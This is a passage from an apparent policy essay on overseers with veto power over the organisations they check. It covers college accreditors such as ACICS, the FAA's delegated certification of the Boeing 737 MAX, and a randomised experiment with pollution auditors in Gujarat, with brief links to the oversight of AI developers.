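Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under ordinary directors, whom investors could replace. They are likely right, but ordinary directors would probably not have opposed the boycott's critics or dismissed Altman on mission grounds. Avoiding a crisis is the right test of a board for an investor, but whether the board would refuse when it should is a better test for someone relying on it to stop a dangerous product.

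Their preferred remedy is to let a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic does, though they admit that this makes guardians more likely to do too little. The threat of removal discourages reckless vetoes, but it also discourages justified vetoes that would cost investors a great deal of money. The 2008 factory dispute points to another approach. The directors objected to a specific plan before anyone had carried it out, on grounds close to the company's written mission, and Unilever could give way without a public defeat.

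## College accreditors and a sanction too drastic to use

Ben & Jerry's directors could more easily object to closing a factory in 2008 because Unilever could keep it open without doing anyone much harm. American college accreditors can do far more damage. If an accreditor withdraws its approval, the college usually closes and its students have to finish their studies elsewhere.

### Why losing accreditation closes colleges

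Accreditation began as a way for colleges to review one another. It became a veto when Congress made it a condition of federal student aid. Students can use federal loans and grants only at a college accredited by an agency the Department of Education recognizes. More than $100 billion a year depends on these approvals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's College Accreditation Overhaul Moves a Step Forward* (2026). Many colleges, especially for-profit ones, could not survive without that money, according to Local 10's *Accreditor of for-profit colleges loses federal recognition* (2022).

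A school can close within weeks of losing accreditation. On September 16, 2026, the Council on Occupational Education told Georgia Career Institute, which trained beauticians and massage therapists, that it was withdrawing accreditation because the school did not meet the council's financial standards. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Career Institute to close following lost accreditation* reports that the school could have appealed but said it lacked the money, and that it set October 1 as its last day of classes.

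Colleges play a large part in running the accreditors that hold this power. They pay membership dues to their accreditors, as WVPE's *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges* (2026) explains. *Higher Education* (2014), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how accreditors review a college. Volunteers, generally from other member colleges, visit the college and write a report. A board that includes representatives of member colleges then makes the accreditation decision, which can last up to ten years. Accreditors must have standards for student achievement, but the law forbids the Education Department to specify those standards.

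### How often accreditors use the power

From October 2009 to March 2014, accreditors sanctioned 621 schools, about 8% of their members. They put 328 on probation and withdrew accreditation from 66, less than 1% of members. About two-thirds of those 66 had already received at least one other sanction during the period.

GAO then tested whether schools with worse student results were more likely to be sanctioned. It combined several measures, such as graduation, dropout and loan default rates, and compared the worst quarter of schools with the best quarter. Overall, the worst quarter were no more likely to go on probation or lose accreditation, but schools with weak finances were more likely to. The results differed between regional accreditors, whose members are mostly public and nonprofit colleges, and national accreditors, whose members are mostly for-profit.

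| Type of accreditor | For-profit share of members | Weak student results made probation or withdrawal more likely? | Weak finances made it more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | 4% | Yes | Yes |
| National | 83% | No | Yes |

The finding about student results does not prove that accreditors deferred to bad colleges. Official graduation rates leave out part-time and returning students, and an accreditor may press a college to improve without imposing a formal sanction. Accreditors also told GAO that they found academic quality much harder to judge than finances. But regional accreditors faced the same difficulty and still acted more often against schools with weak results. Regional and national accreditors oversee different kinds of college, so comparing them can't show whether for-profit membership made the national accreditors more lenient.

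The consequences of a refusal may also help explain why finances mattered so much. A college that is running out of money may close soon whatever its accreditor does, so withdrawing accreditation does little extra harm. A profitable college that teaches badly has more students to displace and more money for lawyers. In the earlier inequality, C is small for the first college and large for the second. GAO did not test this explanation, but one accreditor's representative said that policymakers think accreditors withdraw approval too rarely, while the public in the affected region may react angrily when they do.

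### ACICS, Corinthian and ITT

One national accreditor, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), became notorious for the colleges it approved. According to iNFOnews' *Accreditor of for-profit colleges loses federal recognition*, ACICS at one time had more than 240 member institutions, and in 2015 its members enrolled over 600,000 students and received $4.76 billion in federal aid. Its members included two large for-profit chains, Corinthian Colleges, which collapsed in 2015, and ITT Technical Institute, which collapsed in 2016.

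ACICS kept Corinthian accredited until it went bankrupt. By then, two federal agencies and nearly two dozen state attorneys general had sued the chain or were investigating it (ProPublica's *Sen. Warren Slams For-Profit College Accreditor*). ACICS had put a Corinthian campus on an "honor roll" only months before the Education Department forced the chain to shut down (ProPublica's *Who's Regulating For-Profit Schools*).

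At a Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren asked ACICS's president, Albert Gray, how many lawsuits it would take for him to look again at a college. He answered that the investigations she had listed were "just that: investigations", ProPublica reported. Closing a college over an allegation that later fails in court would be a serious injustice. But an accreditor can act on an allegation without treating it as proven, by issuing a show-cause order that requires the college to demonstrate why it should keep its accreditation. The college then has to supply the evidence, as in Aghion and Tirole's footnote.

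ACICS's own inspections produced little evidence of this kind. The Century Foundation's *Public Comment to the National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity* quotes ACICS teams' reports on campuses of ITT and another chain, Kaplan. The teams listed the steps in recruiting a student, such as an interview, a tour and a discussion of financial aid, and recorded that the recruiting was ethical. These lists do not show what recruiters promised students. The think tank chose the examples to argue against ACICS, so they may not be typical, but they show that an inspection can give the overseer little information.

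The people making the decisions also had close ties to the industry. ProPublica found that two-thirds of the ACICS commissioners since 2010 had worked as executives at for-profit colleges while serving. A third worked at colleges facing lawsuits, investigations or extra federal scrutiny, according to Higher Ed Dive. It also reports ACICS's reply that commissioners had to withdraw from cases involving their own colleges. Under that rule, an executive could still go easy on a competitor because a strict precedent could later apply to her own college, or because the competitor's executives might one day review it.

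ACICS also depended on fees from the organizations it reviewed, as auditors do, so expelling a large chain would have reduced its income. Weak inspections, industry ties, the potential loss of fees and concern for students who would have nowhere to study all favored leaving Corinthian alone. The public record doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

### How ACICS lost its own recognition

The Education Department had a similar veto over ACICS, since an accreditor without federal recognition cannot qualify its member colleges for student aid. In June 2016 department staff listed 21 areas in which ACICS had broken federal rules and recommended ending its recognition, according to Penn Today's *Call to Shut Down a Controversial Accreditor Could Shake For-Profit Higher Ed*. ACICS admitted it had problems. It promised to check colleges' claims about student success, some of which had turned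 out to be inflated, and to have an ethics board review its directors' conflicts of interest (Fortune's *This watchdog of for-profit colleges is in danger of getting shut down*, 2016).

The department ended recognition that December, citing "pervasive compliance problems", and ACICS sued. In 2018 a judge ordered the new education secretary, Betsy DeVos, to reconsider because her predecessor had not taken all the evidence into account. DeVos restored ACICS's recognition. Two years later, according to iNFOnews, a USA Today investigation found that ACICS had approved a college in South Dakota that showed no evidence of having students or faculty. Department staff again recommended ending ACICS's recognition. BestColleges' *College Accreditor ACICS to Shut Down* reports that the department rejected ACICS's last appeal in August 2022 and that ACICS decided the next month to close.

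By then ACICS oversaw only about two dozen colleges with 3,800 students, according to Higher Ed Dive. Many members had closed or moved to other accreditors while its future was in doubt. So the first decision had a large effect even though it did not last, and it made the second much less disruptive. The department also gave the remaining colleges 18 months to find a new accreditor. But the delay did not help earlier students. In the week of the final decision, the department forgave nearly $4 billion in debt that more than 200,000 former ITT students owed, Local 10 reports.

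### Why a harsher power can win less

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) explains how a drastic veto can weaken the person who holds it. In the paper's model, an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. The worse that fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget they will accept to avoid it.

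Their example comes from Oregon, where school districts could spend a certain amount without asking voters. The amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916, and in many places it was zero. Voters in those districts had to choose between the proposed budget and having almost no money for schools. Romer and Rosenthal therefore predicted that, other things equal, those districts would spend more than districts that could spend a large amount without a vote, but they did not test the prediction in this paper.

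The same reasoning applies to an overseer who wants a safety delay. Suppose that management proposes to delay a product by x months and would prefer no delay at all. The overseer wants a delay of v months, and a month too few is as bad for her as a month too many. If she refuses the proposal, the outcome is as bad for her as a delay of q months, where q is at least v. (This version is an illustration and does not appear in the paper.)

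If she accepts a delay shorter than she wants, the result is v − x away from her preference. If she refuses, it is q − v away. She therefore accepts when v − x is no greater than q − v, which means when x is at least 2v − q. If management knows this, it offers a delay of exactly 2v − q, or no delay if 2v − q is zero or less. The table gives the results when she wants a delay of four months.

| A refusal is as bad for her as a delay of | Cost to her of refusing | Shortest delay she accepts |
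|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 6 | None |
| 6 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 4 months | 0 | 4 months |

In the first row, the overseer loses 4 if there is no delay and 6 if she refuses, so she prefers no delay to refusing. Her power to refuse gains her nothing here, even though it is at its most drastic. In the last row, refusing leads to exactly the delay she wants, so she has no reason to accept a shorter one.

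A veto holder is weaker when her refusal would harm things she cares about. Withdrawing accreditation, for example, hurts the students whom the accreditor is supposed to protect. Dismissing a chief executive can similarly harm more than the executive, as OpenAI's directors discovered. A fine that executives had to pay personally could be severe without making a veto holder reluctant to impose it, because it would harm only management.

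Romer and Rosenthal suggest that the same problem could affect an apparently strict reform under which a program's budget would fall to zero unless legislators approved it again. An agency whose work is essential could ask for more money because legislators would not dare to let it close. A fallback budget above zero might control its spending better.

### Deterrence and graded sanctions

The opposite argument is that a drastic power works even if no one uses it. Management may want to avoid a refusal even more than the overseer does, and if it believes she would refuse, it will offer her what she wants. The model rules this out by assuming that she accepts any proposal that leaves her better off than refusing, and that management knows this.

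Suppose instead that management thinks there is a probability r that she will refuse any delay shorter than four months, and that a refusal is as bad for management as a delay of q months. Offering no delay is then as bad, on average, as a delay of r × q months, so management offers the full four months when r × q is above 4. That requires r to be above 40% if q is 10, and above 67% if q is 6. The harsher power now works better because management gives in to it even when it thinks she probably won't use it.

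It is hard for a veto holder to convince management that she would carry out a threat that leaves her worse off. Accreditors have an advantage because they oversee many colleges. Closing one may persuade hundreds of others to improve, so an accreditor that cares about all of them can accept the immediate harm. A board that oversees a single company has no others to deter, although refusing a proposal now may earn it more respect in later disputes with the same managers.

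A withdrawal rate below 1% fits the deterrence argument, since colleges that fear losing accreditation will meet the standards, but it fits deference equally well. But at national accreditors, weak student results did not make probation or withdrawal more likely, so colleges had little reason to fear the consequences of teaching badly. ProPublica also found that colleges under ACICS had the lowest graduation rates of any accreditor's members, though part of that gap may reflect the students they admitted.

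The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made the best-known case for graded sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They describe enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines towards revoking a license, but only if the company does not cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator with only an extreme sanction is often unwilling to use it, and that companies know this. They still keep the extreme sanction at the top, because companies are more likely to cooperate early if the regulator can impose harsher penalties later.

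Accreditors already have something like this pyramid. GAO lists extra monitoring, shorter periods of accreditation, warnings, probation and show-cause orders, all less severe than withdrawing accreditation. A lack of milder options therefore does not explain why ACICS kept Corinthian accredited. An overseer also needs enough information to know when to use these measures and a reason to use them, and ACICS's inspections, funding and leadership gave it little of either.

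Milder sanctions can also be drastic when a college is already weak. The University of Valley Forge in Pennsylvania decided to close in 2026 after its accreditor issued a show-cause order, without waiting to see whether it would lose accreditation, according to CBS News' *University of Valley Forge in Pennsylvania to close when summer semester ends* (2026). Hampshire College in Massachusetts survived its accreditor's challenge in 2019 but closed after a second one in 2026, according to NEPM's *AIC president seeks solutions in reaction to threat of probation* (2026). Both colleges had serious financial problems and might have closed anyway, but an accreditor that expects a college to close in response has reason to hesitate even over a warning.

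### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has recently used graded sanctions against accreditors themselves. In October 2026 the Education Department found that three large accreditors of career schools were breaking its rules, but it let all three keep their recognition. Duane Morris' *Department Of Education Tightens Oversight Of Three Large Accrediting Agencies* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that all three have a year to comply. Two of them, including the council that had just closed Georgia Career Institute, cannot accredit new institutions in the meantime and must certify every month that they are obeying the limits. If either misses one certification, the department can end its recognition immediately.

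The department is using a limited penalty and keeping a drastic one in reserve, which resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. Current students keep their federal aid, so the department can impose the limited penalty without hurting the people it wants to protect. The accreditors lose potential members, and one accreditor has about 300 applications on hold. It will not be clear before the October 2027 deadline whether the penalty improves the accreditors' supervision.

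New federal rules that take effect in July 2027 address some of the older weaknesses, although colleges will still pay the accreditors that review them. Accreditors will have to consider results for individual programs, including graduation rates and graduates' earnings, and set minimum expectations, though the department will not decide what those minimums are. The rules also strengthen requirements that accreditors be independent of trade associations, according to Duane Morris' *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026).

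The rules also show that others can use a drastic power for their own purposes. Donald Trump called accreditation his "secret weapon" against what he regards as left-wing universities, and the rules will require accreditors to consider colleges' policies on intellectual diversity. Bob Shireman, a former Education Department official, told WVPE that the government could use accreditors to influence which viewpoints colleges present. IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Secret Weapon' Against Colleges Goes Live in July* (2026) reports that the department denies the rules let it police speech. A college that could lose all its federal aid may yield to pressure before anyone settles what the rules require.

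Colleges can also change accreditors more easily. The department dropped its detailed advance review of such moves in May 2025, and the new rules confirm that a college need not wait for approval and make it easier to start an accreditor. Higher Ed Dive's *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* reports Under Secretary of Education Nicholas Kent's claim that existing accreditors have acted as a "cartel". Competition could give colleges an alternative to a slow or unreasonable accreditor, but critics quoted in Diverse's *Department of Education Relaxes Accreditation Change Rules, Raising Quality Concerns* expect colleges to look for the most lenient one. New America's *Meet the Would-Be Accreditors Tied to Predatory For-Profit Colleges* found former for-profit college executives among the leaders of two proposed accreditors.

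Easier switching makes a refusal less harmful to students, because their college may survive under another accreditor. In the delay model, this would make an accreditor more willing to refuse. But the college would also have less to fear from a refusal, and a strict accreditor could lose members and their dues to a lenient one. The rules bar a college from switching to escape enforcement, but it can switch before the department has examined its reasons, so the department may have to reverse the switch afterward.

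## Boeing, the US aviation regulator and dependence on the developer's engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, gets its budget from Congress, unlike accreditors, which depend on dues from the colleges they review. No manufacturer can sell an airliner for use in the country without the FAA's certificate, but the agency relies on manufacturers' own engineers to do much of the checking on its behalf. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a jet that dates from 1967. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

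The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its main findings on certification agree with those of the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel's FAA members had not worked on the 737 MAX.

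### How delegated certification works

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under the present system, fully in place since 2009, the FAA authorizes a company to set up a unit of employees who decide on its behalf whether parts of a design meet the agency's rules. The company still pays these engineers. The FAA intended to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety.

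Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, and they covered five families of Boeing aircraft. As work on the 737 MAX progressed, the FAA delegated more of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing's unit was responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016.

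The FAA kept its formal authority throughout, since only it could issue the certificate. But for most tasks it would learn about a problem only if a Boeing employee chose to report it. An FAA investigation had already found Boeing's delegated engineers representing the company's interests when they should have represented the agency's. In a 2015 settlement, Boeing had to agree that the two people in charge of their unit would not advocate for the company.

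### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the plane harder to handle in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air, although the plane had two such sensors.

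Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual turns at high speed. In June 2013 its staff agreed to describe the software as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegated engineer agreed to this plan, and the House committee found no evidence that the engineer told the FAA about it.

Boeing had a large financial interest in avoiding extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the 737 MAX in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. Boeing and the FAA both wanted a plane that would not crash, but their interests differed on training.

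Boeing also had a warning that pilots might react too slowly if MCAS went wrong. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so after four seconds a pilot would have to correct just over one degree of movement, which Boeing assumed would be manageable. After ten seconds, the stabilizer could have moved more than twice as far. At least four delegated engineers knew about the test. No rule required Boeing to report the result, and the committee found no evidence that anybody did.

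In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a version of MCAS that could move the stabilizer further at low speed, because flight tests had shown that the plane behaved poorly close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. One of them, the chief project engineer, later told the committee that he had not known that MCAS used only one sensor or could activate repeatedly, and that he had not heard of the ten-second test.

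Hours after Boeing approved the redesign, it asked the FAA to let it delete MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the deletion also left the FAA board that sets training requirements without full information about MCAS. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours, with no simulator session.

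Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the redesign, and it left the new low-speed role out of some of the safety documents it submitted. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The FAA had kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated them to Boeing's unit. Some FAA staff received briefings on MCAS, though the panel could not find out what Boeing had told them. The information was spread across many documents and separate groups of officials, so people at the FAA could know that MCAS existed without knowing how it had changed.

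In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

### Pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers

Some of the delegated engineers had noticed the danger. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, another raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues, especially Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concerns, which never reached the FAA.

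Later that year Boeing surveyed its delegated engineers, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Engineers who felt pressure may have been more eager than others to answer, or more afraid to, so the true share could be lower or higher. Those who felt pressure also didn't necessarily approve anything unsafe. But the FAA relied on these engineers for information, and many of those who responded were worried about reporting pressure.

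Boeing's procedures also made it harder for engineers' concerns to reach the FAA. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a delegated engineer with a problem first had to try to solve it within Boeing's unit. Engineers could contact the FAA directly only to find out how it wanted them to show compliance with a rule, and they then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. An engineer who followed the procedures could therefore keep a serious doubt from the FAA without intending to hide anything.

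### FAA specialists whom their managers overruled

In other cases, the FAA's own specialists had the information they needed and objected, but their managers sided with Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes two examples, one about the 737 MAX's rudder cable and the other about lightning protection on Boeing's 787 Dreamliner.

Managers can have good reasons to overrule a specialist. Someone who studies one kind of failure may demand an expensive change that hardly reduces the overall risk. Neither dispute was related to the two crashes, but the committee concluded that some of the managers' decisions appeared to break the FAA's own rules or guidance.

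A draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in February 2020 suggests that the problem went beyond two disputes. Of those who responded, 49% believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% named fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report problems. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56% thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. The survey took place after the crashes, when staff may have been more critical than they were in 2016. Still, specialists who expect to be overruled have less reason to investigate, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts for any subordinate.

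### Missing information, missing expertise and overruled expertise

Accounts of the 737 MAX often treat these problems as one, though each needs a different remedy. For example, PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the international panel had found that Boeing withheld information and the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS.

| Problem | Evidence at the FAA | Possible remedy |
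|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Officials did not know about the redesign or the ten-second test | Duties to disclose, direct contact with the company's engineers |
| Missing expertise | Few specialists in how pilots interact with automated systems | More and better-paid specialists |
| Overruled expertise | Managers rejected specialists' advice on the rudder cable and lightning protection | Written reasons, outside review of disputes |

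In the case of MCAS, the evidence is strongest for missing information. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate review of its new use of the stabilizer. It thought that review would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. This judgment is hypothetical, but it comes from people who certify aircraft professionally. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, similarly found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so better compliance with the existing rules would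 not have been enough.

The FAA lacked expertise too. The panel found that some engineers in the supervising office had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the plane. It also found no study to support the four-second assumption. NASA research on airline pilots had measured much longer reaction times, which the FAA could have learned without Boeing's help.

There is no similar evidence that FAA managers overruled their own specialists on MCAS. The engineers who raised warnings worked for Boeing, and their colleagues there dismissed the warnings. If those engineers had worked for the FAA, the agency would at least have had their objections on file. Because the FAA had delegated the work to Boeing, objections dismissed inside the company did not reach the agency.

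A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters which step is weakest. Suppose there is a 20% chance that news of a flaw reaches the regulator, an 80% chance that its staff then recognize the danger, and an 80% chance that managers support them. The regulator stops the flaw about 13% of the time. If the staff always recognized the danger, this would rise to only 16%, but if the news arrived 80% of the time, it would rise to 51%. If the managers were the weak point instead, more information would help as little as better specialists do here. Outside evaluators who rely on an AI developer's own tests may also not receive news of flaws.

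### The decision to ground the planes

Missing information is a weaker explanation for what the FAA did after the first crash. On November 7, 2018, nine days after the crash, the agency ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling a stabilizer that moves when it should not. This was a graded sanction, milder than grounding the planes, but it was weak because the FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from its draft. In December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

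The FAA's decision was less reckless than the estimate suggests, because the agency expected a fix long before most of the predicted crashes would have happened. If those crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of at least one in the next six months would be about 22%. The true figure would have been lower because many of the planes were not yet in service. But even a much smaller chance of a crash that could kill more than 100 people is a large risk to accept to avoid a temporary grounding.

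It isn't clear how much the most senior officials knew about this risk. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. An agency can therefore have the information it needs without a senior official knowing it.

After the second crash, on March 10, 2019, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. The FAA first said that it lacked the data to justify a grounding, then issued its order on March 13 after identifying similarities between the crashes. The similarities raised p, the probability that the danger was real, in the earlier inequality. The other regulators' decisions had probably also lowered C, because many of the planes were already grounded and an American order would do less additional harm to Boeing and the airlines.

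The FAA had little reason to fear that a grounding would be overturned, yet it grounded the plane only after 157 more people had died. Boeing's employees could not reverse the order by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did, and it was still in force 18 months later.

The FAA's dependence on Boeing continued even while the 737 MAX was grounded. A staff report by the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests were supposed to help the FAA decide whether the planes could fly again. The staff also concluded that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

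### The case for delegation

The engineers who build a new Boeing system know it better than anyone outside the company, and the FAA would have to hire a very large staff to repeat their work. The FAA has delegated some certification work for more than 50 years, and most other countries' aviation authorities also delegate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, provided the regulator stays closely involved.

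Flying also became very safe under this system. In the five years before the panel reported, there was about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. US airlines had had only one passenger death in more than ten years. A manufacturer has strong reasons to avoid crashes, which can cost it far more than a discount to Southwest.

This record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but delegation may not be the reason, since engines, pilot training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Airliners also stay in service for a long time, so many of the planes in these figures were certified before the present system was fully in place in 2009. The 737 MAX is a better test of how the system worked in the 2010s, though it is only one model.

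Judging by these numbers, the FAA also seems to have a less expensive option than replacing Boeing's 1,500 people. It could leave routine work to the company and use its own specialists on the few systems that are new and could cause a crash. That was the original plan for delegation, but it works only if the FAA can tell which systems those are. Boeing made that harder by presenting MCAS as part of an existing system. The US drug regulator does more of this work itself, with a large staff of reviewers.

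### Reforms since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the pilots, a description that fits MCAS. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. The FAA also approves delegated engineers individually and can fine companies whose managers interfere with their work. When the inspector general's report came out in February 2021, the chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) urged the agency to implement the law "without delay".

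The new duties most directly address missing information. They do less to protect specialists' advice, which FAA managers can still reject. Disclosure also depends on the manufacturer recognizing which details matter, and in 2016 Boeing's chief project engineer did not know some of the most important facts about MCAS.

The act also set up a panel of experts to review safety culture at Boeing and other companies with delegated powers. In February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety. It found that Boeing's reorganization of its unit gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against delegated engineers. But managers could still affect the engineers' pay and ranking for layoffs, so k, the personal penalty for opposing the company, remained.

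The FAA has also changed who inspects finished planes. Each new plane needs its own certificate showing that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its general authority to do delegated work, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates. Boeing and FAA inspectors alternate weeks, so the agency can compare Boeing's inspections with its own. The comparison can reveal careless inspections, but it would not have exposed MCAS, because the planes that crashed had the software Boeing designed for them.

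## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Economists checked private pollution auditors much as the FAA now checks Boeing's inspectors, by comparing their readings with independent ones from the same factories. For about half the factories, selected by lottery, they also changed who chose and paid the auditor. The lottery makes this better evidence of cause than most research on company boards.

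### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution in the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and required auditors to renew their certification every two years. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

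Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, but the visits and laboratory work would have cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported. Plants could choose lenient auditors, so a reputation for leniency brought an auditor more business. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that nobody followed them up, but lost the case.

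### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The ordinary system continued at 240 of them. The other 233 had a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
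- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked some plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two systems at that point. A standard deviation measures how widely the pollution readings varied.

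| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

Under both systems, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so some of the gap in the ordinary system may not have been the auditors' fault. But this does not explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new system. The ordinary audit readings also looked invented. For airborne particles, 73% of ordinary audits reported a level between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant would pass without seeming suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

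The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Assigned auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, at plants where the average was 191 and the limit was 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the overall fall in emissions at 28%.

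The effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on honesty. Emissions fell mainly in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the estimated effect also comes from a few extremely high readings at plants in the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

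The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants were also the most likely to be penalized if auditors reported accurately. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The auditors had no veto, but they informed a regulator that did, and plants responded where the regulator was likely to act.

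### Which part of the package worked

The lottery shows that the new system as a whole made audits more accurate. It doesn't show how much random assignment of auditors, central payment and re-checks each contributed, because every plant in the new system got all three. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Higher pay alone is also unlikely to explain the improvement. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more, but the average fee rose by only about $420, so an auditor who did not fear a re-check would have earned more by continuing to invent readings.

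The evidence for the accuracy bonus by itself is weaker. When the bonus began, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. But all the assigned auditors became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year might have contributed.

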